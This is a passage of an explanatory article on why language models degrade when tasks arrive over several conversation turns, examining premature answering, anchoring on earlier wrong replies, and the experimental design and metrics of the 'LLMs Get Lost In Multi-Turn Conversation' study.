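# Premature answers and anchoring on early errors as causes of failure in multi-turn conversations with language models

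## What premature answering and anchoring on early errors are

Premature answering and anchoring on early errors are two behaviors of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model answers prematurely when it offers a complete solution before the user has supplied the facts needed to find the right one. It anchors on an early error when it bases later replies on its own earlier wrong answer or assumption. Both behaviors appear in conversations where a person explains a task bit by bit. Researchers suspect that they are why models often fail at a task when the facts arrive over several messages, even though they can solve it when the same facts are in one message.

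The diagnosis comes mainly from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by four researchers at Microsoft Research and Salesforce Research. They split ordinary test problems into pieces, gave the pieces to 15 models one message at a time, and found that scores fell by an average of 39 percent. They named this failure "lost in conversation". Whether the two habits cause the failure or only occur alongside it is a separate question, and answering it requires defining each habit carefully.

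### How a chat model handles several turns

A turn is one user message together with the model's reply to it. The model retains nothing from one turn to the next, even though the user may feel they are talking to someone who remembers. Each time the user writes, the software sends the model the whole transcript so far, and the model produces the text that comes next. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its programming interface "stateless" for this reason. It says developers who want to continue a conversation must add the model's last reply to the history, and by default they send the full history again with each request. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers who build on the GPT models, describes the same arrangement. Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers and supply the transcript to the model from there, but OpenAI still bills all the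 earlier text as input.

The model's input at every turn therefore includes its own earlier replies, in the same stream of text as the user's words, with labels marking who wrote what. If the model produced a wrong number in its second reply, that number is part of the input for every later reply, and nothing in the mechanism removes it or flags it as wrong. Anthropic tells developers that they may also write "assistant" messages themselves, so the transcript doesn't have to be genuine. Researchers can use this to change a model's past replies and see what happens to its next one.

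Chance also affects what a model writes. A model writes its reply one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, but Laban and colleagues point out that tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change which token that is when the probabilities are nearly equal.

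In a multi-turn conversation, unlike a one-message exchange, a reply that is poor by chance affects later replies because it becomes part of the model's input. The model may respond to the same opening message with a question in one run and a guess in another, and the two conversations then become increasingly different. A single run is weak evidence of how a model handles a given conversation, so the study simulated each one ten times.

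### How models respond to incomplete requests

An underspecified request lacks facts needed to determine the right answer. Such requests are normal in human speech. Laban and colleagues trace them to people's tendency to use no more words than they have to, which the linguist George Kingsley Zipf called the "principle of least effort" in 1949.

The study sorts every reply to these requests into one of seven types. The scheme adapts one that Christine Herlihy and colleagues published in 2024, when they found that GPT-4 tended to answer directly even when a query was underspecified. The examples below are invented replies to a user who has asked only how long it will be before a boy named Jay is ready for a snowball fight.

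| Reply type | What the reply contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer attempt | A complete proposed solution | "Jay will be ready in two hours." |
| Clarification | One short question about a specific missing point | "How many snowballs does Jay want?" |
| Interrogation | Several questions at once | "How many does he want? How fast does he make them? Has he started?" |
| Discussion | Detailed talk about the problem, without an answer, a specific question or a refusal | "We can divide the number of snowballs by Jay's hourly pace." |
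| Hedging | Several candidate answers, each under its own condition | "If he wants 10, half an hour. If he wants 50, more like two and a half." |
| Refusal | A refusal with no follow-up question or request | "I can't answer that with so little information." |
| Missing | Nothing | (an empty reply) |

Only answer attempts receive a score. An answer attempt is a reply that would leave the user with a final answer if the conversation stopped there, so a hint or a formula does not qualify. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified the replies. In a sample checked by hand, about 95 percent of its labels were judged correct.

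A premature answer is one the model attempts before the user has supplied the facts that determine the answer. The alternative is abstention, which means declining to answer yet because information is missing. A model can abstain by asking a clarifying question or by simply refusing, though a question is more useful to the user. Hedging falls between the two, since the reply contains guesses but states the assumption behind each.

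Calling an answer "premature" suggests that the model could have waited. In two of the study's six tasks, captioning a table and summarising a set of documents, it could not, because the task called for an updated version at every turn. The researchers counted every reply in these tasks as an answer attempt. A model could still anchor on an early draft, but the draft itself is not evidence that the model answered too soon.

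### The snowball problem, turn by turn

One of the study's problems comes from GSM8K, a collection of elementary mathematics word problems. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Two every 15 minutes is 8 an hour, so his stock grows by 12 an hour and he needs

60 / (20 − 8) = 5 hours.

The multi-turn version splits the problem into five pieces, which the paper calls "shards", each carrying a single fact or condition. The first shard is the question of how long it will take before Jay is ready. The other four add, in order, that he is preparing for a snowball fight with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The model's replies in the following walk-through are invented to illustrate the two habits.

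Suppose the user reveals the shards in that order. After the first two turns, the model has no numbers, so any answer would have to use invented ones. After the third, it has a rate but no target. After the fourth, the request appears complete, so the model divides 60 by 20 and replies that Jay needs 3 hours.

That reply is correct given what the user has said so far, but it is premature because the user has not yet mentioned a fact that changes the answer. Nothing in the text shows that a fact is missing, and many people would also have said 3 hours. When the model answers in the first turn, however, the missing facts are obvious, so a careful reader would have known to wait. The term covers both cases.

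The fifth turn adds the melting, which gives the model all the information it needs. The model could then revise its existing answer. In 3 hours, 24 snowballs melt, and making 24 more at 20 an hour takes 1.2 hours, so the revised answer is 4.2 hours. This is anchoring because the revision includes the melting but still builds on the old answer and its assumption that Jay keeps every snowball he makes. During the additional 1.2 hours, another 9.6 snowballs melt on average, which leaves Jay with 50.4 instead of 60.

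Repeating the repair adds less time each round. The second round adds 0.48 hours and the third adds 0.192. Each correction is 0.4 times the previous one because Jay loses 8 snowballs for every 20 he makes. The sum 3 + 1.2 + 0.48 + 0.192 + … approaches 3 / (1 − 0.4) = 5 hours but doesn't reach it in a finite number of steps. A model that sets aside the 3-hour answer can get 5 hours directly by dividing 60 snowballs by the net gain of 12 per hour.

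A model can reach the correct answer by building on an earlier wrong one. Replacing the 24 melted snowballs at the net rate of 12 an hour takes 2 hours, and adding those to the original 3 gives the correct 5. Errors arise when the model also keeps the faulty assumption behind the old answer. The study scores each conversation by its best answer attempt, so a model that says 3 hours and later says 5 gets full marks. An early wrong answer can therefore lower the score only by affecting later replies, and any claim that premature answers cause the failure requires evidence that something like anchoring follows them.

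Laban and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which a simulated user asks Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, for the total calories in Andrew's pastries and gives no further details. The model makes up four pastries, including a chocolate croissant and a hazelnut tiramisu strip, and assigns calories to each. When the user mentions 200 mini cinnamon rolls and then 300 mini blueberry muffins, the model adds them to its list as the fifth and sixth types. The user then says that a mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one, and the model spends much of its reply adjusting the pastries it invented. It eventually calculates 40,000 calories for the rolls and, one turn later, 45,000 for the muffins, but it stops there instead of adding the two to get the correct answer, 85,000.

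The paper attributes the failure to the clutter that began in the first turn. This is a reasonable reading, since the invented pastries do visibly persist. But the final error was a forgotten addition, which a small model might have made anyway, and one transcript isn't enough to determine the cause.

### How anchoring differs from similar failures

Giving in to pressure is close to the reverse of anchoring. A model that gives in abandons a correct answer because the user objects to it, whereas an anchored model keeps a wrong answer after the user has supplied facts that refute it. The University of Arizona's *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* reports tests of seven models for giving in to pressure. Laban had also studied this problem in a 2023 paper, where challenging a model's answer was enough to lower its performance. In the snowball conversation,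 the user adds a fact without challenging the model's answer. Laban and colleagues did notice their simulated user correcting the model, but only rarely.

Models also overlook facts in very long texts, particularly in the middle, but that is unlikely to explain much here because the texts were short. No task in the study needed more than 20,000 tokens, and all but the summarising task typically fitted within 8,000. The snowball problem is a few lines long. In a related finding, when models summarised documents that arrived over several turns, they cited those from the first and last turns more often than those in between. The study treats this "loss-in-middle-turns" as a separate effect.

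Psychologists use "anchoring" for a bias in human judgement in which people who have just seen a number tend to give estimates too close to it, even when the number is irrelevant. The answer of 4.2 hours looks similar, because it is an adjustment in the right direction that stops too soon. However, a person's anchor often comes from outside and may be arbitrary, while the model's anchor is its own earlier reply, which is part of its input. Using the same word for both means only that the results are similar, not that they have the same cause. Laban and colleagues mostly write instead that models "overly rely" on previous answer attempts.

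### The study and its reception

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* first appeared as a preprint in May 2025. Philippe Laban and Jennifer Neville of Microsoft Research wrote it with Hiroaki Hayashi and Yingbo Zhou of Salesforce Research. The technology press covered it within weeks, beginning with The Decoder's *AI chatbots become dramatically less reliable in longer conversations, new study finds*.

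A revised version appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference, and won one of its two Outstanding Paper awards in April. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, the award committee (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) praised the experimental design. It also discussed "the use of dated models" (the newest in the study are from April 2025) and concluded that the findings remain relevant to current models, though only repeat tests can confirm that judgement.

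Most of the public attention came in February 2026. Windows Central's *Even Microsoft says that AI chatbots get dumber the longer you talk* gave a fair account of both premature answering and anchoring on early errors. RBC-Ukraine's *AI chatbots get dumber?* (2026) repeated that account but called the reliance on a first answer the "foundation effect". Also that month, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the tests on newer models and found a somewhat smaller drop in accuracy.

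Some of this coverage was misleading. Headline writers blamed the length of the chat, though a snowball conversation lasts only five turns. RBC-Ukraine reported that overall performance fell by 15 percent, but that figure is the fall in models' best-case scores. More importantly, Windows Central and RBC-Ukraine wrote that the researchers had analysed more than 200,000 conversations, but did not mention that all of them were simulated.

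GPT-4o-mini, not a human, played the user. It had the full list of shards and was told to be lazy, keep its messages short and reveal at most one shard at a time. The total is large because the study tested 15 models on around 100 problems in each of six tasks, presented each problem in three ways and ran everything ten times, at a cost of about $5,000. It reflects how thoroughly the study sampled the models' behaviour, not how often real chats go wrong.

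The paper describes its experiment as a controlled stress test and lists how its simulated user differs from a person: it states its goal in the first message, never gives up in frustration, and has always supplied every necessary fact by the end. For these reasons, the paper says, real conversations will probably go worse. It also acknowledges that revealing facts in such small pieces is unrealistic and may be harder on the models than ordinary use, so the test could instead overstate the problem.

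## The controlled experiment: the same task in one message or in several

To test whether a model does worse when facts arrive in pieces, researchers need two versions of the same problem, with the same facts and the same correct answer. Most earlier tests of multi-turn conversation used chains of separate subtasks, which have no one-message version to compare with. Laban and colleagues instead took existing single-message test problems and split them across several messages.

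### How the researchers split an instruction

In their formal definition, an instruction q consists of a main goal and a set of clarifications that together determine the correct answer:

q = [goal, (c₁, c₂, …, cₘ)]

A sharded version is a list of short messages, or shards, [s₁, s₂, …, sₖ], that together convey the same goal and clarifications as the original instruction. It must keep all necessary information, state the goal in the first shard, make sense with the other shards in any order, divide the content into as many shards as possible, and stay close to the original wording.

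GPT-4o wrote the first draft. It split each instruction into segments, and the researchers dropped any instruction that yielded fewer than three. GPT-4o then rewrote the segments as conversational messages, starting with the goal, and was instructed to keep that first message as short as a search query. This can make the first message vaguer than the original question. In the snowball problem, for example, the target of 60 moved from the question to a separate message.

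The researchers then tested each draft by having a model attempt three versions ten times each: the original instruction, a single message listing all the shards, and the same list shuffled with the goal still first. They kept the instruction only if both lists scored at least 80 percent of the original's average. Two of them then reviewed every remaining instruction by hand, and could edit, add or remove shards or reject the instruction entirely.

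This procedure favours problems with several distinct conditions. The experiment used only 45 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a collection of short Python exercises, because the rest were too simple to produce enough shards. The results therefore apply only to requests with several parts.

### How a simulated conversation runs

The simulated user opens with the first shard, and the model under test can reply in any way. If the task needs a database layout or a list of software tools, the model gets this from the start, but is not told that more information will follow. When GPT-4o-mini labels a reply an answer attempt, it also extracts the answer so that the surrounding explanation doesn't interfere with grading. A program specific to the task then scores the extracted answer.

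The simulated user then picks the shard that best fits the conversation and rephrases it casually. If the model has asked how many snowballs Jay wants, the user can reveal that fact next. If the model asks about something that no shard covers, the user replies with something like "I don't know". The conversation ends when an answer is correct or when no shards remain. The grade never enters the transcript, so the model gets no signal from it that an attempt has failed.

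In the captioning and summarising tasks, the shards arrive in prepared messages instead of from a model playing the user. For the other four tasks, the researchers inspected conversations by hand (200 according to the text, 100 according to the results table). About 96 percent of user messages revealed exactly one complete shard, and answer extraction worked 97 percent of the time. Many of the errors were harmless or were corrected later in the conversation, and the researchers judged 98 percent of the conversations valid. Simulation errors this infrequent can't account for a drop of tens of points.

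### Six tasks and fifteen models

| Task | What the model must produce | Source of the problems | Instructions | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A Python function | HumanEval and LiveCodeBench | 100 | Right if it passes the test cases |
| Database | A query in the database language SQL | Spider | 107 | Right if it returns the same results as a reference query |
| Actions | Commands that operate software tools | Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 105 | Right if equivalent to the reference commands |
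| Math | A number | GSM8K | 103 | Right if it equals the reference answer |
| Data-to-text | A one-sentence caption for a table | ToTTo | 120 | 0 to 100, by overlap with human captions |
| Summary | A summary of about 20 documents, with citations | Summary of a Haystack | 92 | 0 to 100, by a model that judges coverage and citations |

Success on the four right-or-wrong tasks counts as 100 and failure as 0, which puts all six tasks on one scale. The 15 models came from eight developers and included two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which generate intermediate steps before they reply. All 15 ran at temperature 1. Two small models, Phi-4 and OLMo-2-13B, skipped the summarising task because they could not take in enough text.

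### The size of the drop

Scores were lower in the sharded setting than in the full setting for 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task. The exception was Cohere's Command A, which scored 27.7 for captions in the full setting and 27.9 in the sharded one, although Laban and colleagues write that every model got worse on every task. The table shows the general pattern for three of the 15 models, with the full score followed by the sharded score in each cell.

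| Model | Code | Database | Actions | Math | Data-to-text | Summary | Share of full score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.4 → 21.7 | 64.1 → 25.9 | 82.9 → 45.5 | 63.9 → 37.4 | 13.7 → 13.3 | 7.6 → 3.4 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6 → 72.6 | 93.0 → 46.0 | 94.7 → 62.9 | 91.7 → 70.7 | 54.6 → 28.6 | 26.5 → 13.3 | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4 → 68.1 | 97.3 → 43.8 | 97.8 → 36.3 | 90.2 → 64.3 | 54.8 → 46.2 | 31.2 → 24.9 | 64.5% |

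The headline figure of 39 percent comes from averaging ratios like those in the last column. GPT-4.1's math score, for example, fell from 91.7 to 70.7, so the model kept 77 percent of it. Averaging such ratios over each model's tasks and then over the 15 models gives 61 percent, a relative fall of 39 percent. The plain average of all the scores falls by almost the same proportion, from about 67 to about 40, or 27 points.

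The paper's introduction also reports average performance of 90 percent in one message and 65 percent over several. That is a drop of 25 points, or about 28 percent in relative terms, so it cannot be the same quantity as the 39 percent. The paper does not specify which models or tasks the 90 and the 65 cover, and they do not match the averages in its main results.

Scoring well in the full setting did little to protect a model from losing points when the task was split across several messages. Models kept between 50.5 percent (OLMo-2-13B) and 66.1 percent (Llama 4 Scout) of their full score, with the most capable models near the top of that range. The reasoning models did no better than the rest, with o3 keeping 64 percent and DeepSeek-R1 61 percent. The task mattered more than the model's strength. Averaged over all 15 models, database scores fell from 88 to 36, while math scores fell from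 87 to 60.

### Checking whether the rewording is to blame

Splitting an instruction changes its wording as well as its timing, so the shards might be less clear than the original or might have lost a fact. The concatenated setting tests for this by listing all the shards in one message, one per line, and asking the model to take all of them into account. If the rewording caused the drop in scores, scores would fall here too, but they hardly did, averaging 95.1 percent of the full scores. On the four right-or-wrong tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 in the full setting, 90.9 in the concatenated setting and 59.1 in the sharded setting.

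The concatenated scores were close to the originals partly because the selection trial had already removed any instruction that scored below 80 percent of the original in concatenated form. The 95.1 percent is therefore not a fair estimate of how well models cope with rewording in general, and three of the weaker models lost 8 to 14 percent even on the selected instructions. The concatenated condition still works as a control because the sharded conversations used the same instructions. However, it doesn't cover the simulated user's further rephrasing of each shard during the conversation, and only the inspection by hand checks the quality of that rephrasing.

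The comparison shows that performance drops and that the wording of the shards did not cause the drop. It does not show what did, because the concatenated and sharded settings differ in several ways. In the sharded setting, the facts arrive at different times, the model replies before it has all of them, and those replies stay in its input. The last message also contains one small fact instead of a complete request. Any of these differences could worsen the final answer, and separating their effects requires experiments that change one at a time, for instance by restating all the facts at the end.

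Sheer length is an unlikely explanation, since most of the conversations were short.

### Aptitude and unreliability

An average can fall in different ways. A model might lose the ability to solve some problems at all, or it might still solve all of them but less consistently. Laban and colleagues used their ten runs per instruction to tell these apart. If S₁ to S_N are the scores from N runs of one instruction, they define:

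- average performance: P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N
- aptitude: A = 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability: U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude measures best-case performance, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. The researchers compute both for each instruction and then average over instructions.

In the worked example, an imaginary model attempts ten instructions ten times each, and every answer is either right or wrong. In the full setting, the model always solves nine of the instructions and never solves the tenth, so P = 90, A = 90 and U = 0. In the sharded setting, P falls to 60, which can happen in at least three ways.

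| Sharded result | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved | P | A | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability lost | 6 | 0 | 4 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Consistency lost | 0 | 9 (in 6 or 7 runs of 10) | 1 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Some of each | 3 | 5 (in 6 runs of 10) | 2 | 60 | 80 | 50 |

The paper gives the last value of U as 60, but by its definition the value should be 50, the average of five instructions with a gap of 100 and five with a gap of 0.

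In the real data, aptitude fell by about 16 percent, from roughly 76 to 65 points, and unreliability rose by 112 percent, from roughly 24 to 50. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mostly become less reliable in conversation and lose only a little ability. They also found that more capable models were more reliable in single messages, but nearly all models were about equally unreliable over several turns.

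### How much the unreliability figure adds

These measures behave oddly on the four of the six tasks that have only two possible scores. If a model succeeds in eight of ten runs of one instruction, the 90th percentile is 100 and the 10th percentile is 0, so unreliability is 100. If it succeeds in only two, all three figures are the same. Any result from two to eight successes gives the maximum unreliability. The figure can be low only if the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

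Unreliability therefore rises almost automatically when a high success rate falls to a middling one. Suppose a model had the same chance of solving every problem, 95 percent in one message and 60 percent over several turns. With the usual percentile interpolation, its unreliability over ten runs would go from about 12 to about 96, even though only its success rate had changed. The pattern among single messages has a similar explanation, since strong models solve nearly every problem there, which leaves little room for a gap between good runs and bad ones.

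Aptitude has the opposite weakness and barely reflects large losses. If a model solves a problem in ten out of ten runs when it comes in one message, but in only two out of ten when it comes over several turns, its aptitude on that problem is 100 in both settings. The "minor loss in aptitude" is therefore compatible with a severe loss of performance on problems that the model can still occasionally solve.

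The doubling of unreliability is thus largely the 39 percent drop in another form, so it shouldn't be counted as a second, independent finding. It does show that many failures occurred on problems that the same model solved in other runs. If the model had instead always failed certain problems once they arrived in pieces, as in the first row of the worked example, the average could have been the same, but unreliability would have stayed low. Something that varies between runs, such as what the model happens to write in its early replies, must matter a good deal.

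Tasks with graded scores offer a partial check. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) measured aptitude and unreliability on question answering scored by degree of overlap with the right answer. For systems that first look up relevant documents, sharding raised unreliability in all ten models, but only by 5.1 to 7.8 points. Without the lookup, aptitude fell and unreliability did not change. The tasks and models differ from the original ones, so scoring may explain only part of the difference in results, but they show that sharding does not always raise unreliability sharply.

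### Two messages or eight

Revealing one small fact per message could be an unusually harsh way to test a model. In their preprint, Laban and colleagues cite earlier work that found slightly and severely incomplete requests equally common in public chat logs, so they tested coarser splits. They took 31 instructions with eight shards each and had GPT-4o merge the shards into versions with seven down to two, plus a version with everything in one message. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then attempted each version ten times. The table gives their unreliability.

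| Number of shards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 | 49 | 46 | 65 | 65 | 62 | 68 | 71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32 | 45 | 65 | 58 | 53 | 59 | 56 | 56 |

Splitting the task into two messages lowered GPT-4o's aptitude from 100 to 87 and raised its unreliability by 30 points. With more messages, its aptitude stayed around 90. Laban and colleagues infer that how finely the task is split matters little, and that models are reliable only when they receive everything at once.

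Their reading fits GPT-4o-mini, whose unreliability shows no clear trend beyond three shards. It fits GPT-4o less well. GPT-4o's unreliability rose by 52 points in total, 30 of them between one shard and two and the other 22 as the split got finer. With only 31 instructions, a single problem that switches from consistent to mixed results moves the figure by about 3 points, so small fluctuations mean nothing, but the rise from 49 to 71 is harder to dismiss as noise. GPT-4o users were probably better off sending two messages than eight.

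The jump at two shards may also be larger than usual. The instructions in this test are more complicated than most in the main experiment, which typically have three to five shards, and Laban and colleagues acknowledge that even half of such a complicated instruction is a lot to combine.

### A task that did not suffer

If receiving a task over several turns were harmful in itself, models should do worse on every task. The researchers also tested a seventh task, translation, using 30 German documents of ten sentences each. In the sharded setting, the user supplied two sentences per turn, and the model had to translate everything it had received so far. The researchers scored the translations with BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations.

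Neither model did worse in the sharded setting. GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 in the full setting and 42.1 in the sharded one, and GPT-4o went from 35.9 to 40.9. Laban and colleagues say this is because a translator can mostly work sentence by sentence. Later sentences rarely make the translation of earlier ones wrong, so the model can keep its earlier work and add to it. They caution that BLEU is poor at detecting document-wide problems, such as inconsistent word choice.

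In the summarising task, the user also just keeps supplying more text, but GPT-4o's score fell from 23.9 to 10.6. New documents can change what belongs in a summary and which sources each point should cite, so the model has to rework what it wrote before. The contrast between the tasks suggests that models have trouble when new information requires them to revise or combine, rather than in every multi-turn conversation. Anchoring on earlier answers would produce this pattern, but so would difficulty combining scattered facts, even without an earlier answer.

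The researchers propose from this that a task is vulnerable if it asks the model to produce new content, has several separate requirements, and each new fact can change the whole solution. They present this as a hypothesis, and results from two models on one extra task are weak evidence for it.

### Turning down the randomness

Much of the failure varies from run to run, so less randomness might help. To test this, the researchers took 40 instructions from the four tasks scored as right or wrong and ran each 20 times per condition, at temperatures of 1, 0.5 and 0 for both the model and the simulated user.

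Lowering the temperature reduced unreliability sharply when the whole task came in a single message. In this full setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 at temperature 1 to 2.8 at temperature 0, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 16.0 to 6.8. In sharded conversations, where the task was split across several messages, unreliability was still 29.7 for GPT-4o and 30.5 for GPT-4o-mini with both sides at temperature 0. On right-or-wrong tasks, this means that each model still solved about three problems in ten in some runs but not in others, because unreliability there is close to the share of problems with mixed results.

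Laban and colleagues call lower temperature "ineffective" in conversation, which is slightly too strong. With both the model and the simulated user at temperature 1, the figures had been 41.0 for GPT-4o and 49.8 for GPT-4o-mini, so lowering both temperatures helped somewhat. But a human user has no temperature setting, and when the simulated user stayed at 1, lowering only the model's temperature reduced GPT-4o's figure from 41.0 to 31.8 and did not help GPT-4o-mini. The researchers attribute this to tiny differences that cascade, since one different word in an early reply can lead the user to reveal a different fact next.

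### Limits of the simulation

Scoring each conversation by its best answer attempt favours the sharded setting. A problem with five shards can give the model five tries, compared with one in the full setting, and a lucky guess in the second turn counts in full even if the model later abandons it. The true gap at the end of a conversation is therefore probably wider than 39 percent. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted 414 of the tasks and graded only the final reply. Its eight models, most of them newer, averaged 91.7 percent in one message and 55.4 percent over several turns.

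A less visible rule has the opposite effect. The conversation stops when the shards run out, so a model that responds to the last fact with another question gets no chance to answer. A real user would have replied. The paper does not report how often this happened.

It is less clear whether simulated users make the test too easy or too hard. Two later studies support the researchers' expectation that real conversations go worse. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, compared GPT-4o in the role of the user with a model trained to imitate real users, and found that GPT-4o's simple, direct messages made the assistant's job easier. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) tested agents on customer-service problems and found that they succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulated users than with human customers. In one example, a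 human customer gave details tersely and bit by bit, whereas GPT-4o gave them up front in polished sentences. The sharded setting removes that particular advantage, because the simulated user may reveal only one fact at a time.

Simulators can also err in the opposite direction. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) warns that when a simulated user leaves out a requirement, the assistant appears to have failed. The manual inspection suggests that such omissions were rare in the original experiment.

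All the tasks have definite answers or reference texts to compare with, so the experiment doesn't test whether models get lost when they help someone write a story, where no answer is simply wrong. The tasks are all in English, apart from the German source texts for translation, and none involves images or sound. The set of models is also fixed. Researchers can rerun the procedure on later models with the code in Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*, but exact repetition becomes impossible as developers withdraw the original models.

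## What the conversation logs show about early answers and reused errors

The controlled experiment showed that scores fall when a task arrives in pieces, but not which feature of the conversation lowers them. To find out, Laban and colleagues went back to the logs of the same simulated conversations, sorted them by how the model had behaved, such as how soon it first answered, and compared the scores. They found four patterns, which they call "specific causes" of the failure.

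The method doesn't support wording that strong, because the researchers only observed when a model answered and did not control it. Whatever led a model to answer early in one conversation may also have made that conversation go badly.

### Scores by the timing of the first answer

The researchers sorted the conversations into five groups by how far into the conversation the first answer attempt came, then averaged the scores in each group. A conversation's score is still that of its best attempt.

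This comparison was possible only for Math and Code, because models mostly answered in the first turn on the other four tasks, leaving too few late answers. Captioning and summarising required a first-turn answer, but in Database and Actions the models answered early without being required to. The table gives the average score in each group for six of the 15 models and for all 15 together.

| Model | First fifth | Second fifth | Third fifth | Fourth fifth | Last fifth |
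|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.0 | 41.4 | 56.2 | 65.6 | 90.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.9 | 52.7 | 60.6 | 69.0 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1 | 45.7 | 53.5 | 64.6 | 63.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5 | 43.1 | 53.5 | 66.4 | 50.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 39.8 | 36.8 | 51.0 | 57.9 | 64.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 17.6 | 32.7 | 37.7 | 47.3 | 26.4 |
| All 15 models | 30.9 | 40.5 | 51.7 | 60.4 | 64.4 |

The average score more than doubles from the earliest group to the latest, and every model scores higher in the last group than in the first. But DeepSeek-R1 loses 16 points between the last two groups and OLMo-2-13B loses 21, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout each show a small dip. The paper does not report how many conversations each group contains, so these drops could be due to small samples, or they could mean that waiting does not help every model.

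When GPT-4o first tried to answer in the last fifth of the conversation, it scored 90.4, about the same as when it received the whole task in a single message (88.4 on Code and 93.8 on Math). Most models did not recover that far. On these two tasks, the 15 models averaged about 80 with a single message, 15 points more than when they first tried to answer in the last fifth of the conversation. So even if waiting raises the score, early answering accounts for only part of the loss.

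Comparing the tasks gives some further support to the idea that early answers do harm. Average scores fell by about 52 points on Database and 39 on Actions, where models usually answered at once, but by only 27 on Math and 21 on Code, where they sometimes waited. But the four tasks differ in many other ways. Database, for instance, requires the model to fit every condition into a single query.

### Why late answers might score higher anyway

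A late first attempt is more often right than an early one because it draws on more facts. This explains the conversation scores less well, because a model that answers in the first turn also receives the later facts and can try again after each of them. The early group scores lower even though its models get more attempts than those that wait, and only the best attempt counts.

Differences between the models do not explain the pattern either, since it appears within each model's results. The mix of tasks could matter more, because each group combines Math and Code and the paper does not give the proportions. If the task alone determined the score, every group's average would lie between the model's averages for the two tasks. GPT-4o averages 61.3 on Code and 67.9 on Math, so no mixture of the two could produce its group averages of 36.0 and 90.4. But OLMo-2-13B averages 14.4 on Code and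 46.3 on Math, so a shift from Code to Math could produce almost the whole pattern for that model.

Differences between problems are harder to rule out as an explanation. Some opening messages may be vague in a way that leads a model to guess at once, and those problems may also be harder to solve over several turns. The group of conversations with early answers would then contain more of the hard problems, and its low score would have little to do with answering early. The researchers ran each problem ten times, so they could have checked whether a model did better on the same problem when it waited. The paper does not make this comparison for timing, but others could make it using the code Microsoft has published.

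Even that comparison could not rule out that the model misinterpreted the user's aim in the first turn, and that this caused both the early answer and the later failure. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) identify the root cause as a gap between what the user means and how the model interprets it. Logs that record only when the model answered and how it scored cannot show whether the misinterpretation or the early answer caused the failure.

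### How the simulation's rules affect the timing groups

A conversation ends as soon as the model gives a correct answer, which makes "how far into the conversation" ambiguous. For example, one of the Code problems asks for a function that reports whether a bank account ever drops below zero. If a model guesses the remaining details from the opening message and writes a correct program, the conversation ends after one turn. The attempt came very early relative to the number of shards, but it would belong in the latest group if measured against the turns that took place.

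The paper describes the groups by conversation turns, which suggests that the researchers used the second measure. If they did, every conversation that a model solved at its first attempt would be in the latest group, regardless of how many facts the model had by then. The earliest group would contain only conversations whose first attempt was wrong. Some of the rise from 30.9 to 64.4 would then come from how the groups were defined.

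Conversation length raises a similar problem. If a reply's position is its turn number divided by the total number of turns, the first reply in a four-turn conversation is already a quarter of the way through. Only conversations of five or more turns can then enter the earliest group, and those tend to come from problems with more conditions. If turns are counted from zero, only these longer conversations can enter the latest group instead. The paper does not specify which rule it used.

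The group averages also don't quite match the main results. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 70.9 on Code and 67.3 on Math in the sharded setting, yet none of its five groups averages more than 66.4. An overall average can't exceed the highest group average, so the timing analysis must have left out some successful conversations or weighted them differently.

The table presumably also leaves out some failures caused by waiting. A model that is still asking questions when the shards run out never attempts an answer, so its conversation doesn't fit into any of the five groups.

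These problems make the size of the effect uncertain. Its direction is more credible because it holds for all 15 models and the scoring rule favours early attempts. The timing data support an association between early answers and failure, but probably a smaller one than the headline figures.

### Answers that grow with each attempt

If a model builds on its earlier attempts, material from them should accumulate in later ones. Laban and colleagues looked for this by measuring the length of successive attempts on the Code, Database, captioning and summarising tasks. They counted only the characters in the extracted answer, such as the program itself, and not the surrounding explanation.

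In answers to single messages, programs averaged 706 characters in the full setting and 639 in the concatenated one, and database queries averaged 118 and 126. On every task except captioning, first attempts in sharded conversations were about as long as single-message answers. Later attempts were longer, and the final ones exceeded the length of single-message answers by 20 to 300 percent. The researchers call this the "answer bloat effect" and attribute it to models failing to discard earlier assumptions.

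Some growth in answer length is natural, because each new fact adds a condition for the answer to satisfy. That would explain why a short first attempt grows to the usual length, but not why it grows well beyond it.

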